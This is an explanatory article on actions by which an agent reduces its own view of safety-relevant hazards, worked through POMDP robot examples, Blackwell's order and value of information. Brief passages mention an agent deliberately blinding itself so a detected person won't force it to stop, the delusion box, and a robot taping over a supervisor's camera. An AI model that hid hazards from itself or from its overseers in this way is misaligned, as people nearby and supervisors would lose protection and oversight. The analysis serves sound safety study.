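# Actions that reduce an agent's own ability to perceive safety-relevant facts

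## How an agent acts on what it cannot fully see

In artificial intelligence, an agent is any system that receives observations and chooses actions, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car, or a language model that runs software tools. An agent's actions often change what it can observe next. A robot that lifts a crate in front of its own camera sees less of the floor, and a car that speeds up covers more road than its sensors can check. A language model that reads many files fills up its working memory, and the software around it may then drop a warning when it shortens the record. A hazard is a fact about the world that makes some action harmful. An action is observation-degrading if it leaves the agent with less information about a hazard than it would have observed after some other available action. Some of these actions are sensible and others are reckless, and distinguishing them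 requires a model of how an agent should act when it cannot see everything.

For example, a robot might have to carry a crate across a warehouse aisle. A person is kneeling in the aisle in 2 out of 100 crossings, and the robot hits them if it drives through. A collision counts as a loss of 1000 units and a detour as a loss of 5. The robot's camera has a person detector, and its accuracy depends on how the robot holds the crate. When the crate is low, the lens is clear, and the detector raises an alarm 90% of the time when someone is there and 5% when nobody is. Holding the crate high saves time but covers part of the lens, which changes these alarm rates to 60% and 30%.

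Without a camera, driving through would lose 0.02 × 1000 = 20 units on average, compared with 5 for the detour, so the robot should take the detour. Driving through is better only when the probability of a person is below 5/1000, or 0.005.

### The model

The standard model for problems like this is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Operations researchers developed it from the 1960s on, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, restated it for artificial intelligence. Their POMDP has six parts, (S, A, T, R, Ω, O):

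- S is the set of states. The aisle has two: a person is kneeling there, or it is empty.
- A is the set of actions: approach with the crate low, approach with the crate high, drive through, take the detour.
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. Raising the crate does not move the person, so here the approach leaves the state as it was.
- R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. Costs are negative rewards: −1000 for driving through when someone is there, −5 for the detour.
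- Ω is the set of observations: alarm or silence.
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′. This is the observation channel.

*Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) adds a starting belief and a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" refers to the assumption about T that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

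The observation channel has the action as one of its inputs. For the robot it looks like this:

| Crate | Alarm if a person is there | Alarm if the aisle is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| High | 0.60 | 0.30 |

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) defines the observation function without the action, as O(z | s), so the observation z depends only on the state. In principle this loses nothing, because a modeller can include the height of the crate in the state. But a modeller who forgets to do so has assumed that the robot sees equally well whatever it does. The longer form, which includes the action, is still used, for instance in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), where the aim is to learn T, O and R from recorded experience.

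A few actions only provide an observation. The robot in *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) has a "checkmail" action, which doesn't change the world and produces an observation that depends on whether there is mail. Most actions also change the world. Kaelbling and colleagues don't distinguish between acting to change the world and acting to learn about it, since in general every action does some of both: stopping to ask for directions takes time, and driving on until you crash reveals that the road is a dead end. Lauri and colleagues describe a self-driving car at a junction without signals, which may do best to slow down at first to find out what pedestrians and other drivers intend. Lifting the crate also has both effects, but it reduces what the robot can observe, because the robot saves time by lifting it and loses sight as a result.

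### The belief and how to update it

The agent never sees the state itself. What it can keep is a belief, b, which gives each state a probability in the light of everything the agent has done and observed. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief into a new one:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is a prediction, which updates the old belief to account for how the world may have changed in the meantime. Multiplying by O corrects the prediction with the new observation, and dividing by Pr(o | a, b), the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The prediction is easy to leave out by mistake. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) reports that an earlier version of its own algorithm omitted it and gave wrong beliefs whenever actions could change the state. In the aisle the person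 stays put, so only the correction changes the belief.

In 20 of 1000 hypothetical crossings with the crate held low, someone is kneeling in the aisle, and the detector raises an alarm in 18 and stays silent in 2. In the other 980 the aisle is empty, and the detector raises a false alarm in 49 and stays silent in 931. The detector is therefore silent in 933 crossings, and a person is present in 2 of them, so the probability of a person after silence is about 0.002. It raises an alarm in 67 crossings, and a person is present in 18 of them, so the probability after an alarm is about 0.27. After silence the robot should drive through, because the expected loss is roughly 2, compared with 5 for the detour. After an alarm, the expected loss from driving through is about 269, so the robot should take the detour.

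The update's accuracy depends on the channel used to compute it. Suppose the robot holds the crate high but still uses the low-crate numbers, as it would if its designers had left the action out of O. After silence, it computes a probability of 0.002, but the correct figure is about 0.012, more than five times as high.

The agent also needs to keep its whole belief, not just its best guess. After the alarm, the most probable state is still an empty aisle, at 73%, so a robot that stored only its best guess would drive through. According to *Belief Memory* (2026), existing memory systems for language-model agents similarly store a firm conclusion drawn from a noisy observation, so the uncertainty is gone when the agent retrieves the memory.

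Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains*, say that an agent whose rewards depend on its beliefs cannot "purposely delude itself" into thinking it is in a good state, because of the way it computes its belief. It therefore cannot learn to feel good about things by looking away. The robot example is consistent with this. With the crate low, the robot's probability that someone is in the aisle becomes 0.002 with probability 0.933 and 0.27 with probability 0.067, which still averages to 0.02. The average is also 0.02 with the crate high or a bag over the lens. Covering the camera can keep the robot from finding out that someone is there, but it cannot make the aisle look safer on average. This guarantee requires a correct model and a correct belief update.

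### Why the belief is enough

The history of actions and observations grows with every step, while the belief stays the same size, with one probability per state. The agent can discard the history without losing anything useful. Under the Markov assumption, what happens next depends only on the present state and what the agent does, so the past matters only for what it reveals about the present state, which the belief already includes.

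The same reasoning shows why the best policy, meaning the best rule for choosing actions, can be a function of the belief. Start from the end. With one action left, the agent should pick the one with the highest expected reward, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a), and the history enters this sum only through b. With two actions left it must also count the value of the belief it will hold next, and that belief depends only on b, the action and the observation. Working backwards one step at a time gives

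Vₜ(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₜ₋₁(b′) ]

where Vₜ(b) is the best expected total with t actions left. The first term is what the action earns now. The observation channel appears only in the second. An action that blurs the next observation thus brings its benefit at once, and any harm it does comes later, through decisions the agent makes with a vaguer belief.

If the robot looks twice with the crate low and gets an alarm and then silence, the probability of a person is about 0.037. Silence followed by an alarm gives the same probability, so the robot should take the detour in both cases. Chattopadhayay and Halder also prove a converse. Any other running summary of the past that the agent can update step by step, and that predicts states and observations equally well, must contain the belief, so no coarser summary can meet both conditions.

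All this assumes that the model has the right states. If glare from a lamp hides a person, a second look will miss them too, but an agent whose model has only the states "person" and "empty" will count that look as new evidence that no one is there. Adding glare to the state fixes this but makes the model bigger.

An agent with no memory performs badly. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, in *Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot going from an office to a printer that may be in either of two stretches of hallway that look the same but require opposite moves. If the robot follows a fixed rule that maps its current observation to an action, it takes infinitely many steps on average to reach the printer. If it instead picks a direction at random, going east about 60% of the time, it does eventually reach the printer.

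Finding the best policy exactly is PSPACE-hard, so in practice the computing time can rise steeply as the model grows. Kurniawati (2021), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes (POMDPs) and Robotics*, writes that most test problems had fewer than 30 states until a method that samples beliefs, instead of covering them all, found a good policy for a problem with 870. Approximate methods of this kind have since made POMDPs usable on real robots.

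Some approximations are especially risky when an agent's actions can reduce what it perceives. A popular one is to choose each action as though the agent will see the state perfectly from the next step on. Cassandra and colleagues note that agents following such policies never act to gain information. Under this approximation, the robot with the crate should always carry it high, because covering the lens does no harm if the robot is about to know everything anyway.

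### The tiger problem

The usual small example of an agent that gives up reward for information comes from the same three researchers. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. At the start, the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent earns 10 points for opening the door with the prize and loses 100 for opening the other. It can also listen, which loses it 1 point and tells it which side the tiger is on, correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game begins again.

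Opening a door straight away has an expected value of (10 − 100)/2 = −45. Now let the agent listen once and hear a growl on the left. Its belief that the tiger is on the left rises from 0.5 to 0.85, and opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. That is still worse than paying 1 to listen again. If a second growl also comes from the left, the belief becomes

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.97

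and opening the right-hand door is worth about +6.7. With a single action left, the break-even point between opening and listening is a belief of 0.90, which one growl does not reach and two agreeing growls do. If the second growl comes from the other side, the two cancel and the agent is back at 0.5.

Kaelbling and colleagues computed the best policy for the version of the game that continues indefinitely, with discounting. The agent listens until it has heard two more growls from one side than from the other, then opens the door on the side with fewer growls. At run time, it can track this difference without calculating probabilities. On average, it listens about 2.7 times per round and gains about 4 units of reward. Waiting for a lead of three would raise the average gain to about 5.2 units per round, but the rounds would take longer and the agent would gain less per step. Waiting for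 a lead of three would be better if the agent played only one round and had no time limit.

How much the agent should listen also depends on the penalty for opening the door to the tiger. When Cassandra and colleagues reduced that penalty, the best policy was to listen only once, and when they reduced it further, the best policy was not to listen at all.

Writing down the payoffs does not make an agent follow this policy. In a small test by Chattopadhayay and Halder, gpt-4o, a much older language model, never chose to listen in 40 games. It bet on its first reading and won 32 times, and keeping notes on its beliefs in plain words changed nothing. When separate software computed the belief and showed it the probabilities, the model listened an average of 1.45 times per game and won 38. It won only 21 of a further 25 games with the same set-up, so the better score may be luck, but the model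 listened in both runs.

In the tiger problem, the agent can gather information by listening, but no action makes its hearing less reliable. Opening a door leaves the agent ignorant only because the tiger has moved. To represent the crate, the problem would need a fourth action, such as switching on a fan that is pleasant to have but cuts the accuracy of listening from 85% to 65% for the rest of the round. Kaelbling and colleagues solved a version in which listening is always 65% accurate. The agent then has to wait until it has heard five more growls from one door than from the other, which takes about 15 listens on average, compared with fewer than 3 at 85% accuracy. An agent with a fan has to weigh this extra listening against the fan's comfort before switching it on.

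## What counts as reducing one's own view of a hazard

Lifting the crate and switching on the fan both leave the agent with a worse view than it could have had. The exact meaning of "worse" depends on what the agent needs to find out, how soon it needs to know, and which other action is used for comparison.

### The definition

We first define a hazard variable, H, with one value for each possible state of the hazard. For the robot, H is 1 if a person is kneeling in the aisle when the robot gets there, and 0 if not. Without H, the robot's views with and without the action may not be comparable, since carrying the crate high might worsen the view of the floor but improve the view of the shelf labels. According to *Active Visual Perception* (2025), the value of an observation is meaningful only in relation to a state variable or decision that requires more evidence.

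The definition also needs a time horizon, the point by which the observations have to arrive. If the robot lifts the crate over a barrier and lowers it before reaching the aisle, it has lost no information by the time it must choose.

The definition also needs an alternative action, a′, that the agent is able to take. For a language agent, the surrounding software determines which actions are available. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) points out that a rule for choosing the most useful observation cannot choose one that the software leaves out. For example, an agent with no tool for opening files does not reduce its own view of them by leaving them unopened.

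Suppose the agent takes either a or a′ and then follows the same plan. Kₐ(z | h) is the probability that it will have collected the observations z by the end of the horizon, given that H = h and it began with a. If the state contains more than the hazard, Kₐ averages over the rest using the agent's belief. Action a is observation-degrading relative to a′ if adding noise to the channel Kₐ′ can produce Kₐ, but not the reverse. For the robot, each K is one row of the table of alarm rates.

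*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) contains the closest published definition, which covers an assistant that interferes with a human's observations. It compares channels in the same way, but also requires the alternative to have the same effect on the state and the same immediate reward. Lifting the crate would not meet that requirement because it saves time. Dropping the requirement includes such trade-offs in the definition, but it also means that an action can degrade observations without being a mistake.

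### Turning the clear camera into the covered one

The technical name for this kind of added noise is garbling. One channel is a garbling of another if someone could produce it by taking the other's output and changing it at random, without knowing the state. Suppose a device sits between the clear camera and the robot. It passes on an alarm with probability p and turns silence into an alarm with probability q. To reproduce the covered camera's alarm rates, p and q must satisfy

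0.90p + 0.10q = 0.60 (a person is there)

0.05p + 0.95q = 0.30 (the aisle is empty)

The solution is p ≈ 0.635 and q ≈ 0.282. Both are valid probabilities, so the covered camera is a garbling of the clear one. Solving in the reverse direction gives p ≈ 2.03 and q = −0.8, which are not valid probabilities, so no processing of the covered camera's output can reproduce the clear camera's output. Lifting the crate is therefore observation-degrading relative to carrying it low.

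*Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) offers a more intuitive description of the same noise. It models a degraded sensor as one that, with some probability λ, replaces its reading with a random one that doesn't depend on the state. The covered camera fits this model with λ ≈ 0.65. About 35% of the time, it works exactly like the clear camera. The rest of the time, it raises an alarm with probability 0.44 whether or not anyone is there.

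Garbling matters because of a theorem that the statistician David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) explain its two halves in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*. The easy half is that an agent with the clear camera can never do worse than one with the covered camera, since it could add the noise itself and then act the same way. The hard half is the converse, that if an agent can do at least as well with one channel as with another for every set of payoffs and every prior belief, then the second channel must be a garbling of the first. The ranking of the two cameras therefore doesn't depend on how bad a collision is or how often people kneel in the aisle. Krishnamurthy (2017), in *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing*, uses the same ranking for an agent that chooses at each step between a low-resolution and a high-resolution sensor.

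Noise counts as garbling only if it follows the same rule in every state and is added after the sensor reads the state. *Transitional Conditional Independence* (2021) emphasises the first condition. Without it, a device with direct access to whether someone was in the aisle could imitate any camera. If something distorts the state before the sensor reads it, the result is noisier in the everyday sense but need not be a garbling. *New Sufficient Conditions for Lower Bounding the Optimal Policy of a POMDP* (2018) gives the example of polling a social network whose levels pass on an increasingly distorted signal.

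### When neither view is better

Blackwell's order leaves many pairs of channels unranked. Rauh and colleagues give a simple example, which can be restated in terms of two person detectors. Detector A never raises a false alarm but misses one person in ten. Detector B never misses anyone but raises a false alarm in one of every ten empty aisles. Neither detector is a garbling of the other, so replacing either one with the other is not observation-degrading.

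Judging which detector gives the robot a better view requires choosing a measure, and different measures can give different answers. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about H, in bits. Before looking, the robot has about 0.141 bits of uncertainty about the aisle. Detector A removes 0.121 bits on average and detector B removes 0.064, so A appears to be almost twice as good. But with a collision loss of 1000 and a detour loss of 5, the robot loses about 2.1 units per crossing with A and 0.6 with B. B does better because its many false alarms lead only to detours, while A's rare misses lead to collisions. If the collision loss were 100, A would be the better detector, with a loss of 0.3 units per crossing against B's 0.6.

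When Blackwell's order ranks two channels, mutual information always ranks them the same way. The clear camera removes 0.065 bits of uncertainty and the covered one removes 0.005. The converse fails, even when one channel carries at least as much mutual information as the other for every prior. Rauh and colleagues construct such a pair, and in one decision problem the first channel yields a payoff of 3/8 while the second yields 1/2. Much of the first channel's extra information is about a state in which the choice makes no difference.

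Mutual information is useful when nobody knows what the agent will need to decide. For a known hazard with known losses, decision value is the better measure, since it weights each missed person or false alarm by the loss it causes. Two other tools stay closer to Blackwell's ordering. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) relaxes the definition of garbling so that more pairs of channels can be ranked. Le Cam's deficiency measures how far one channel falls short of imitating another. When detector A imitates detector B as well as it can, its alarm rates are still off by about 0.08, and the same is true when B imitates A.

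### The dual effect

Control engineers described how actions affect what an agent can learn long before anyone applied the idea to AI. Around 1960, Alexander Feldbaum observed that a controller of an uncertain process has two jobs, steering the process and probing it to learn how it behaves. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1974) built a theory on this observation in *Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control*. In their theory, a control input has a dual effect if it changes both the state and how well the controller can estimate it.

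Formally, a system has no dual effect of second order if the covariance of the estimation error x − x̂, given everything the controller has observed, is the same whatever inputs it has applied. Here x is the state and x̂ is the controller's best estimate of it. Engineers call a system without a dual effect neutral. An example is a cart with linear dynamics and a position sensor of constant accuracy. Pushing the cart moves it but doesn't affect how sure the controller is of where it is.

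An action changes how much an agent learns from a reading when the sensor's accuracy depends on where the action takes the agent. In an example from *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026), the agent's predicted position has variance 2 and the sensor noise has variance 1 + x². If the agent stays near x = 0, the noise variance is 1 and a reading reduces the agent's variance to 0.67. If it moves to x = 2, the noise variance is 5 and a reading reduces the agent's variance only to 1.43. The reading provides 0.55 nats of information at x = 0 and 0.17 at x = 2 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). In a simulated choice between rewards in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty* (2026), a sensor that was more accurate at closer range changed both the direction and the size of the best first move.

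In some nonlinear systems, the input determines whether the agent can learn a fact. *Non-uniform Observability for Moving Horizon Estimation* (2021) illustrates this with localisation from bearings alone. A robot that drives straight at a landmark always sees it in the same direction, so it cannot work out the distance, which a curved path would reveal.

Bar-Shalom and Tse also studied when a controller can ignore all this and treat its best estimate as the truth, a policy known as certainty equivalence. They concluded that, for linear systems with quadratic costs, this policy is optimal if and only if there is no dual effect of second order. The "only if" half is wrong. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) describes a system in which certainty equivalence is optimal even though the inputs affect what the controller learns. The system's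 sensor reports nothing on odd steps and only the sign of the position on even steps. A hard push to the right makes the sign predictable, so the controller learns almost nothing from the next reading. But when the estimated position is zero, the best input is no push, which also makes the reading most informative, so the controller has no reason to degrade its own observations.

Even when an action changes what the agent learns, the change may not affect later costs. Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dual Effect and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a controller that applies an input u and observes θu plus noise, where θ is unknown. If the variance of θ starts at 1, an input of 0 leaves it at 1 and an input of 3 reduces it to 0.1. If the future cost is the expected square of θ, learning more about θ moves this figure up or down but doesn't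 change its average, so the input doesn't affect the expected future cost. Wang and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the cost functions with this property are exactly the solutions of a heat equation. Showing that an action reduced an agent's view therefore doesn't establish that it raised the expected future cost.

The dual effect is broader than observation degradation because it includes inputs that improve the agent's estimate as well as inputs that worsen it. It is also narrower, because its second-order version tracks only the covariance of the error over the whole state, and an action could improve the estimate of a robot's position while hiding a person in the aisle.

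### Kinds of loss

An agent can lose sensor input, memory or attention, and each loss may be temporary or permanent.

| Loss | Temporary | Permanent |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor input | A robot lifts a crate in front of its lens | A robot scratches its lens on a shelf |
| Memory | An agent moves a warning to a file it can reopen | An agent deletes the only copy of a warning |
| Attention | A robot ignores its rear camera while it docks | A brief alarm sounds while the agent is ignoring that channel, and nothing records it |

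To cover memory, the definition must be revised so that z stands for the record the agent can still consult at the end of the horizon, and the probabilities run from the start of the task. Otherwise, deleting the record of an alarm after it sounded would seem harmless, because the alarm is by then a settled fact and the deletion reveals nothing new about the aisle. The revised definition also covers context compaction, in which software replaces an agent's earlier conversation with a summary. Liu and colleagues note that an irreversible summary limits later checking, and that further reasoning cannot reconstruct details that never reached the agent.

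Narrowed attention is the hardest kind of reduction to notice, because the sensor still works and the data still arrive. *Agents in the Large* (2026) describes how this happens in agents that handle one task after another. During each task, the objective determines which information the agent looks for, so the agent can miss a fact that matters across tasks until its consequences appear in a later one.

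The loss may also be either a side effect or the purpose of the action. One test is whether the agent would still choose the action if it left the view unchanged. The robot that lifts its crate to save time would still lift it with a camera mounted on its back, so the lost view is a side effect. A robot that lifts the crate because a detected person would force it to stop would have no reason to lift it if the crate couldn't block the camera. In the philosophical extreme, the delusion box, an agent replaces its real observations with ones that its objective rewards. An observer can't tell which case applies from the action alone. Liu and colleagues make this point about actions that gather information, and recommend logging the pending decision and the change in evidence that the agent expected, which would also help here.

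A side effect may also be unavoidable. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) contrasts an agent that breaks a vase on its way across a room with one that breaks eggs to make an omelette. The first agent could have walked around the vase, but the second has to break the eggs. Similarly, a welding robot that must close a shutter over its camera while the arc burns cannot avoid blocking its view, whereas the robot with the crate could carry the crate low.

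### Hard cases

If fog drifts into the warehouse, the robot sees less than it did an hour ago, but none of its actions count as observation-degrading for that reason, because the fog would be there whatever the robot did. Driving from a clear aisle into a foggy one would count. Comparing the robot's present view with its view at the start would give a different and worse answer, because it would give the robot a reason to keep the warehouse doors shut even when people needed to use them. Krakovna and colleagues found that an agent penalised for departures from the starting state similarly interferes with changes it did not cause. In one of their simulations, the agent takes a dish off a conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it.

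A test that uses up its sample can reduce an agent's view of a hazard. Suppose an agent has one drop of a liquid that may be poisonous and puts it on a test strip. If the strip measures only acidity, the agent has destroyed its only chance to find out whether the liquid is poisonous. If the strip also detects poison, but less reliably than a laboratory test due tomorrow, whether using it counts as a reduction depends on the time of comparison, because the agent will know more this evening than if it had waited, but less tomorrow evening.

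A robot switches its camera off now to save battery power so that the camera will still work tonight. This is observation-degrading over the next minute compared with leaving the camera on, but for a hazard that can arise only tonight, leaving it on is the observation-degrading choice. Greenshtein extended Blackwell's order to streams of observations in 1996. *Comparisons of Sequential Experiments for Additively Separable Problems* (2024) explains that one stream ranks above another only if an agent would prefer it for every decision problem that unfolds over time. Neither of the robot's two streams ranks above the other over the whole day, because some decisions are due this minute and others tonight.

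Even the order of the same two observations can matter. In an example from *Strong Dominance for Dynamic Signals* (2024), a decision maker can act after the first observation or pay a small fee to wait for the second. The probability of paying the fee is 13/20 when the more informative observation comes first and 3/5 when the less informative one does. The robot therefore needs more than the definition to decide about the battery. *Nonlinear POMDPs for Active State Tracking with Sensing Costs* (2014) concludes that an agent choosing between sensor settings generally has to consider both each setting's sensing cost and its place in Blackwell's order.

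**No hazard present.** In 980 of 1000 crossings nobody is in the aisle, so no harm results if the robot covers its camera. Covering the camera is still observation-degrading in all 1000. The definition compares what the robot would observe if someone were in the aisle with what it would observe if no one were, and the robot can't know in advance which kind of crossing it is on. A safe crossing is therefore not evidence that the robot had a good view. *Active Visual Perception* similarly holds that final task performance alone cannot show whether an agent chose its observations well.

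The answer changes if a locked fence prevents anyone from entering the aisle. H then has only one possible value, so no channel can provide information about it, and covering the camera does not degrade the agent's view of the hazard.

Suppose a crate starts on the floor directly in front of a robot and completely blocks its camera. Lifting the crate high gives the robot a better view than doing nothing, but a worse view than lifting it low. A claim that an action degrades observation is therefore incomplete without the alternative it is being compared with.

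Research on side effects often uses doing nothing as a baseline, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that inaction is not always safe. In this example, the robot would be blind if it did nothing. Because the robot has to deliver the crate, the better baseline is another reasonable way of delivering it, in this case carrying it low.

### What the definition leaves out

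If the definition allows an agent's action to be compared with any alternative, it also covers an agent that merely fails to look. In the tiger problem, an agent that opens a door without listening has less information than it could have had, but it has not impaired its hearing. Comparing the action with a fixed default separates the two cases. An agent actively reduces its view if its action gives it a worse observation channel than the default would. It fails to look if it keeps the default channel when a better one was available.

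Failing to gather information can be just as harmful. Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a controller that was uncertain how strongly its input would affect the system. In one case it initially estimated that the input had no effect, so the certainty-equivalent controller applied none at first and gained no information about the strength of the effect. Its average cost was 24.1, compared with 17.6 for the best first input.

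Hiding something from a human overseer is different from reducing one's own view. A robot that tapes over a supervisor's camera still sees the aisle as well as before. If it instead lifts a crate in front of its own lens, it blocks its own view but may still be fully visible to the supervisor. If the robot and supervisor rely on the same camera, covering it reduces what both can see.

Damage to the agent's ability to act is also different from a reduced view of a hazard. A robot with broken brakes can see the person but fail to stop. If its lens is covered instead, it can still stop but may not know that it should. Measures designed for the first problem can miss the second. Krakovna and colleagues penalise an agent for making future states harder to reach, in a model where the agent always receives the true state. In that model, a crate in front of the lens is just an object in a new position,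 and the penalty would be small because the robot can easily put it down again.

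## What seeing a hazard is worth

Lifting the crate saves the robot time but worsens its view of the aisle. To decide whether to lift it, the robot has to value the lost view in the same units as the saved time. The usual measure is the value of information, which is the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer described this measure in 1961, and Ronald Howard developed it in a 1966 paper.

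If an agent acts on its present belief b, the best it can expect is

V(b) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) U(s, a)

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a when the state is s. If it first observes o, its belief becomes bₒ and it can expect V(bₒ). It doesn't know in advance which observation it will get, so it averages over them:

Value of information = Σₒ Pr(o) V(bₒ) − V(b)

An agent with several ways to look should subtract the loss each one involves from its value and choose the one with the highest result. Liu and colleagues' version of this rule includes acting immediately as an option with zero loss.

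Some decision analysts use another measure, the most that the decision maker should pay for the information. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the increase in expected utility to compare decision problems when attitudes to risk matter. The robot only minimises its expected loss, so both measures give the same figure for it.

### The crate, high or low

The table shows how much each reading contributes to the robot's expected loss, depending on what the robot does after that reading.

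| Action | Clear lens, silence | Clear lens, alarm | Covered lens, silence | Covered lens, alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through | 2 | 18 | 8 | 12 |
| Detour | 4.665 | 0.335 | 3.47 | 1.53 |

For example, with a clear lens, the detector misses a person in 2 of 1000 crossings, so driving through when it is silent contributes 0.002 × 1000 = 2. The detector is silent in 933 of 1000 crossings, so taking the detour when it is silent contributes 0.933 × 5 = 4.665.

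Without a camera, the robot takes the detour every time and loses 5 units per crossing. With a clear camera, it drives through on silence and takes the detour on an alarm, for an expected loss of 2 + 0.335 = 2.335. The clear camera is worth the difference, 5 − 2.335 = 2.665 units per crossing. With a perfect view, the robot would take the detour only in the 2% of crossings when someone is there, for an expected loss of 0.1, so a perfect view would be worth 4.9.

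The covered camera is worth nothing here because the robot should take the detour whatever the reading, as it would have done without the camera. The detour is the better choice both after silence (3.47 against 8) and after an alarm (1.53 against 12). The readings do carry information, since silence lowers the probability of a person from 0.02 to about 0.012 and an alarm raises it to about 0.039, but neither brings it below the break-even point of 0.005. In a quieter aisle, the covered camera would have some value if the initial probability were between about 0.0025 and 0.0087.

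The robot should therefore carry the crate high only if doing so saves more than 2.665 units.

The clear camera's value comes entirely from avoided detours. A blind robot that always takes the detour never hits anyone. With the clear camera, the robot drives through in 933 of 1000 crossings and hits a person in 2 of them. It saves 4665 units on detours and loses 2000 in collisions, a net gain of 2665. Anyone who finds that exchange unacceptable thinks a collision is worse than 1000 units, and the calculation would need a larger penalty to reflect that view.

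### Why a free look does no harm on average

The value of information was never negative for any of the robot's cameras, and this holds in general. The best-known proof is the statistician I. J. Good's, from 1967. Pettigrew's *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* (2024) credits the philosopher Janina Hosiasson with an earlier proof, from 1931. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a version in two unpublished pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s. The result also follows from the easy half of Blackwell's theorem, because an agent that sees nothing has a channel of pure noise, which is a garbling of every other channel.

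The proof is short. Let

g(o, a) = Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) U(s, a)

This is what action a contributes to expected utility through the cases in which the agent observes o. An agent that chooses before looking gets maxₐ Σₒ g(o, a), and an agent that looks first gets Σₒ maxₐ g(o, a). Let a* be the best choice without looking. For each o, the best action after observing o is at least as good as a*, so maxₐ g(o, a) ≥ g(o, a*). Adding up over all the observations gives

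Σₒ maxₐ g(o, a) ≥ Σₒ g(o, a*) = maxₐ Σₒ g(o, a)

In other words, an agent that looks can always go on to do what it would have done anyway.

The proof depends on four premises:

- The observation costs nothing. Neither side of the inequality includes a price.
- The agent can ignore the observation, so a* is still open to it after every reading.
- Looking leaves the state and the options as they were. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to make sure that it is.
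- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and then takes the action that is best by its new belief.

The third premise needs care when the agent is a language model, since it usually chooses from a few actions it has just generated. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, note that the guarantee then requires the same candidate actions to be available before and after the observation.

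The theorem is about averages, so a true observation can still lead to a worse choice in a particular case. In Pettigrew's example, you think that sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying in is worth 8, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out is worth 7 on average, so you stay in. If you then learn that it isn't raining, the average rises to 10 and you go out. If it turns out to be windy, you get 6 instead of 8. The robot is in the same position in the 2 crossings in 1000 in which the detector misses someone.

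An agent gains from observing only if some possible observation would change its choice. A fact can have large consequences and still not be worth knowing. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark in which a language agent has to plan for someone who knows facts missing from the agent's records. In one task, the agent plans a blend of ingredients for candy. At the true price of glucose syrup, the best possible profit falls from $3250 to $2800, but the best blend stays the same, so the agent gains nothing by asking about the price. The price of maltose is worth asking about because its true value changes the best blend.

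### How a wrong belief leads an agent to cover its camera

The figures so far use the true probability that someone is kneeling in the aisle, 0.02, but the robot can only use the probability it believes. Suppose it believes that someone kneels there in only 1 of 1000 crossings, perhaps because its designers counted people during a quiet week. Without a camera, it would drive through and expect to lose 1. With the clear camera, it would expect to lose about 0.25 on detours and 0.1 on missed people. It therefore values the clear camera at about 0.65, so it lifts the crate if doing so saves 1 unit.

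The robot then drives through every time, because even an alarm from the covered camera raises its belief only to 0.002. Its true expected loss is 20, minus the 1 unit saved. If it had kept the crate low, an alarm would have raised its belief to about 0.018, enough to make it take the detour. It would then have made the same choices as a robot with the correct belief, with an expected loss of 2.335. The clear camera was worth about 17.7 to this robot, 27 times its own estimate. The camera is worth only 2.665 to a robot with the correct belief, because that robot would take the detour even without a clear view.

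The robot's estimate of the camera's value is circular. The camera is valuable because it would make up for a wrong belief, but the robot uses that same belief to make the estimate. Calculating more carefully would not help, since the robot's arithmetic is already correct.

A little doubt would help, however. If the robot gave a 3% chance to a true rate of 0.02 and a 97% chance to 0.001, its overall probability would be about 0.0016, and it would value the clear camera at about 1.16, enough to keep the crate low. The size of the error matters too. A robot that believed the probability was 0.002 would still keep the lens clear, despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

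Economists have studied the same circularity in people. Gagnon-Bartsch, Rabin and Schwartzstein (2023), in *Channeled Attention and Stable Errors*, model someone who pays attention only to what seems useful given their own, possibly mistaken, view of the world. In one example, a patient is sure that she rarely recovers quickly from a cold without medicine, so she tracks her recovery only when she takes it. The medicine does nothing, but she never collects the data that would show this. Larger errors can be more stable in this model, because someone who greatly underestimates a factor has less reason to measure it. Schwartzstein, in *Selective Attention and Learning*, adds that people can't later recall what they never attended to, so the old data are lost even if they change their minds.

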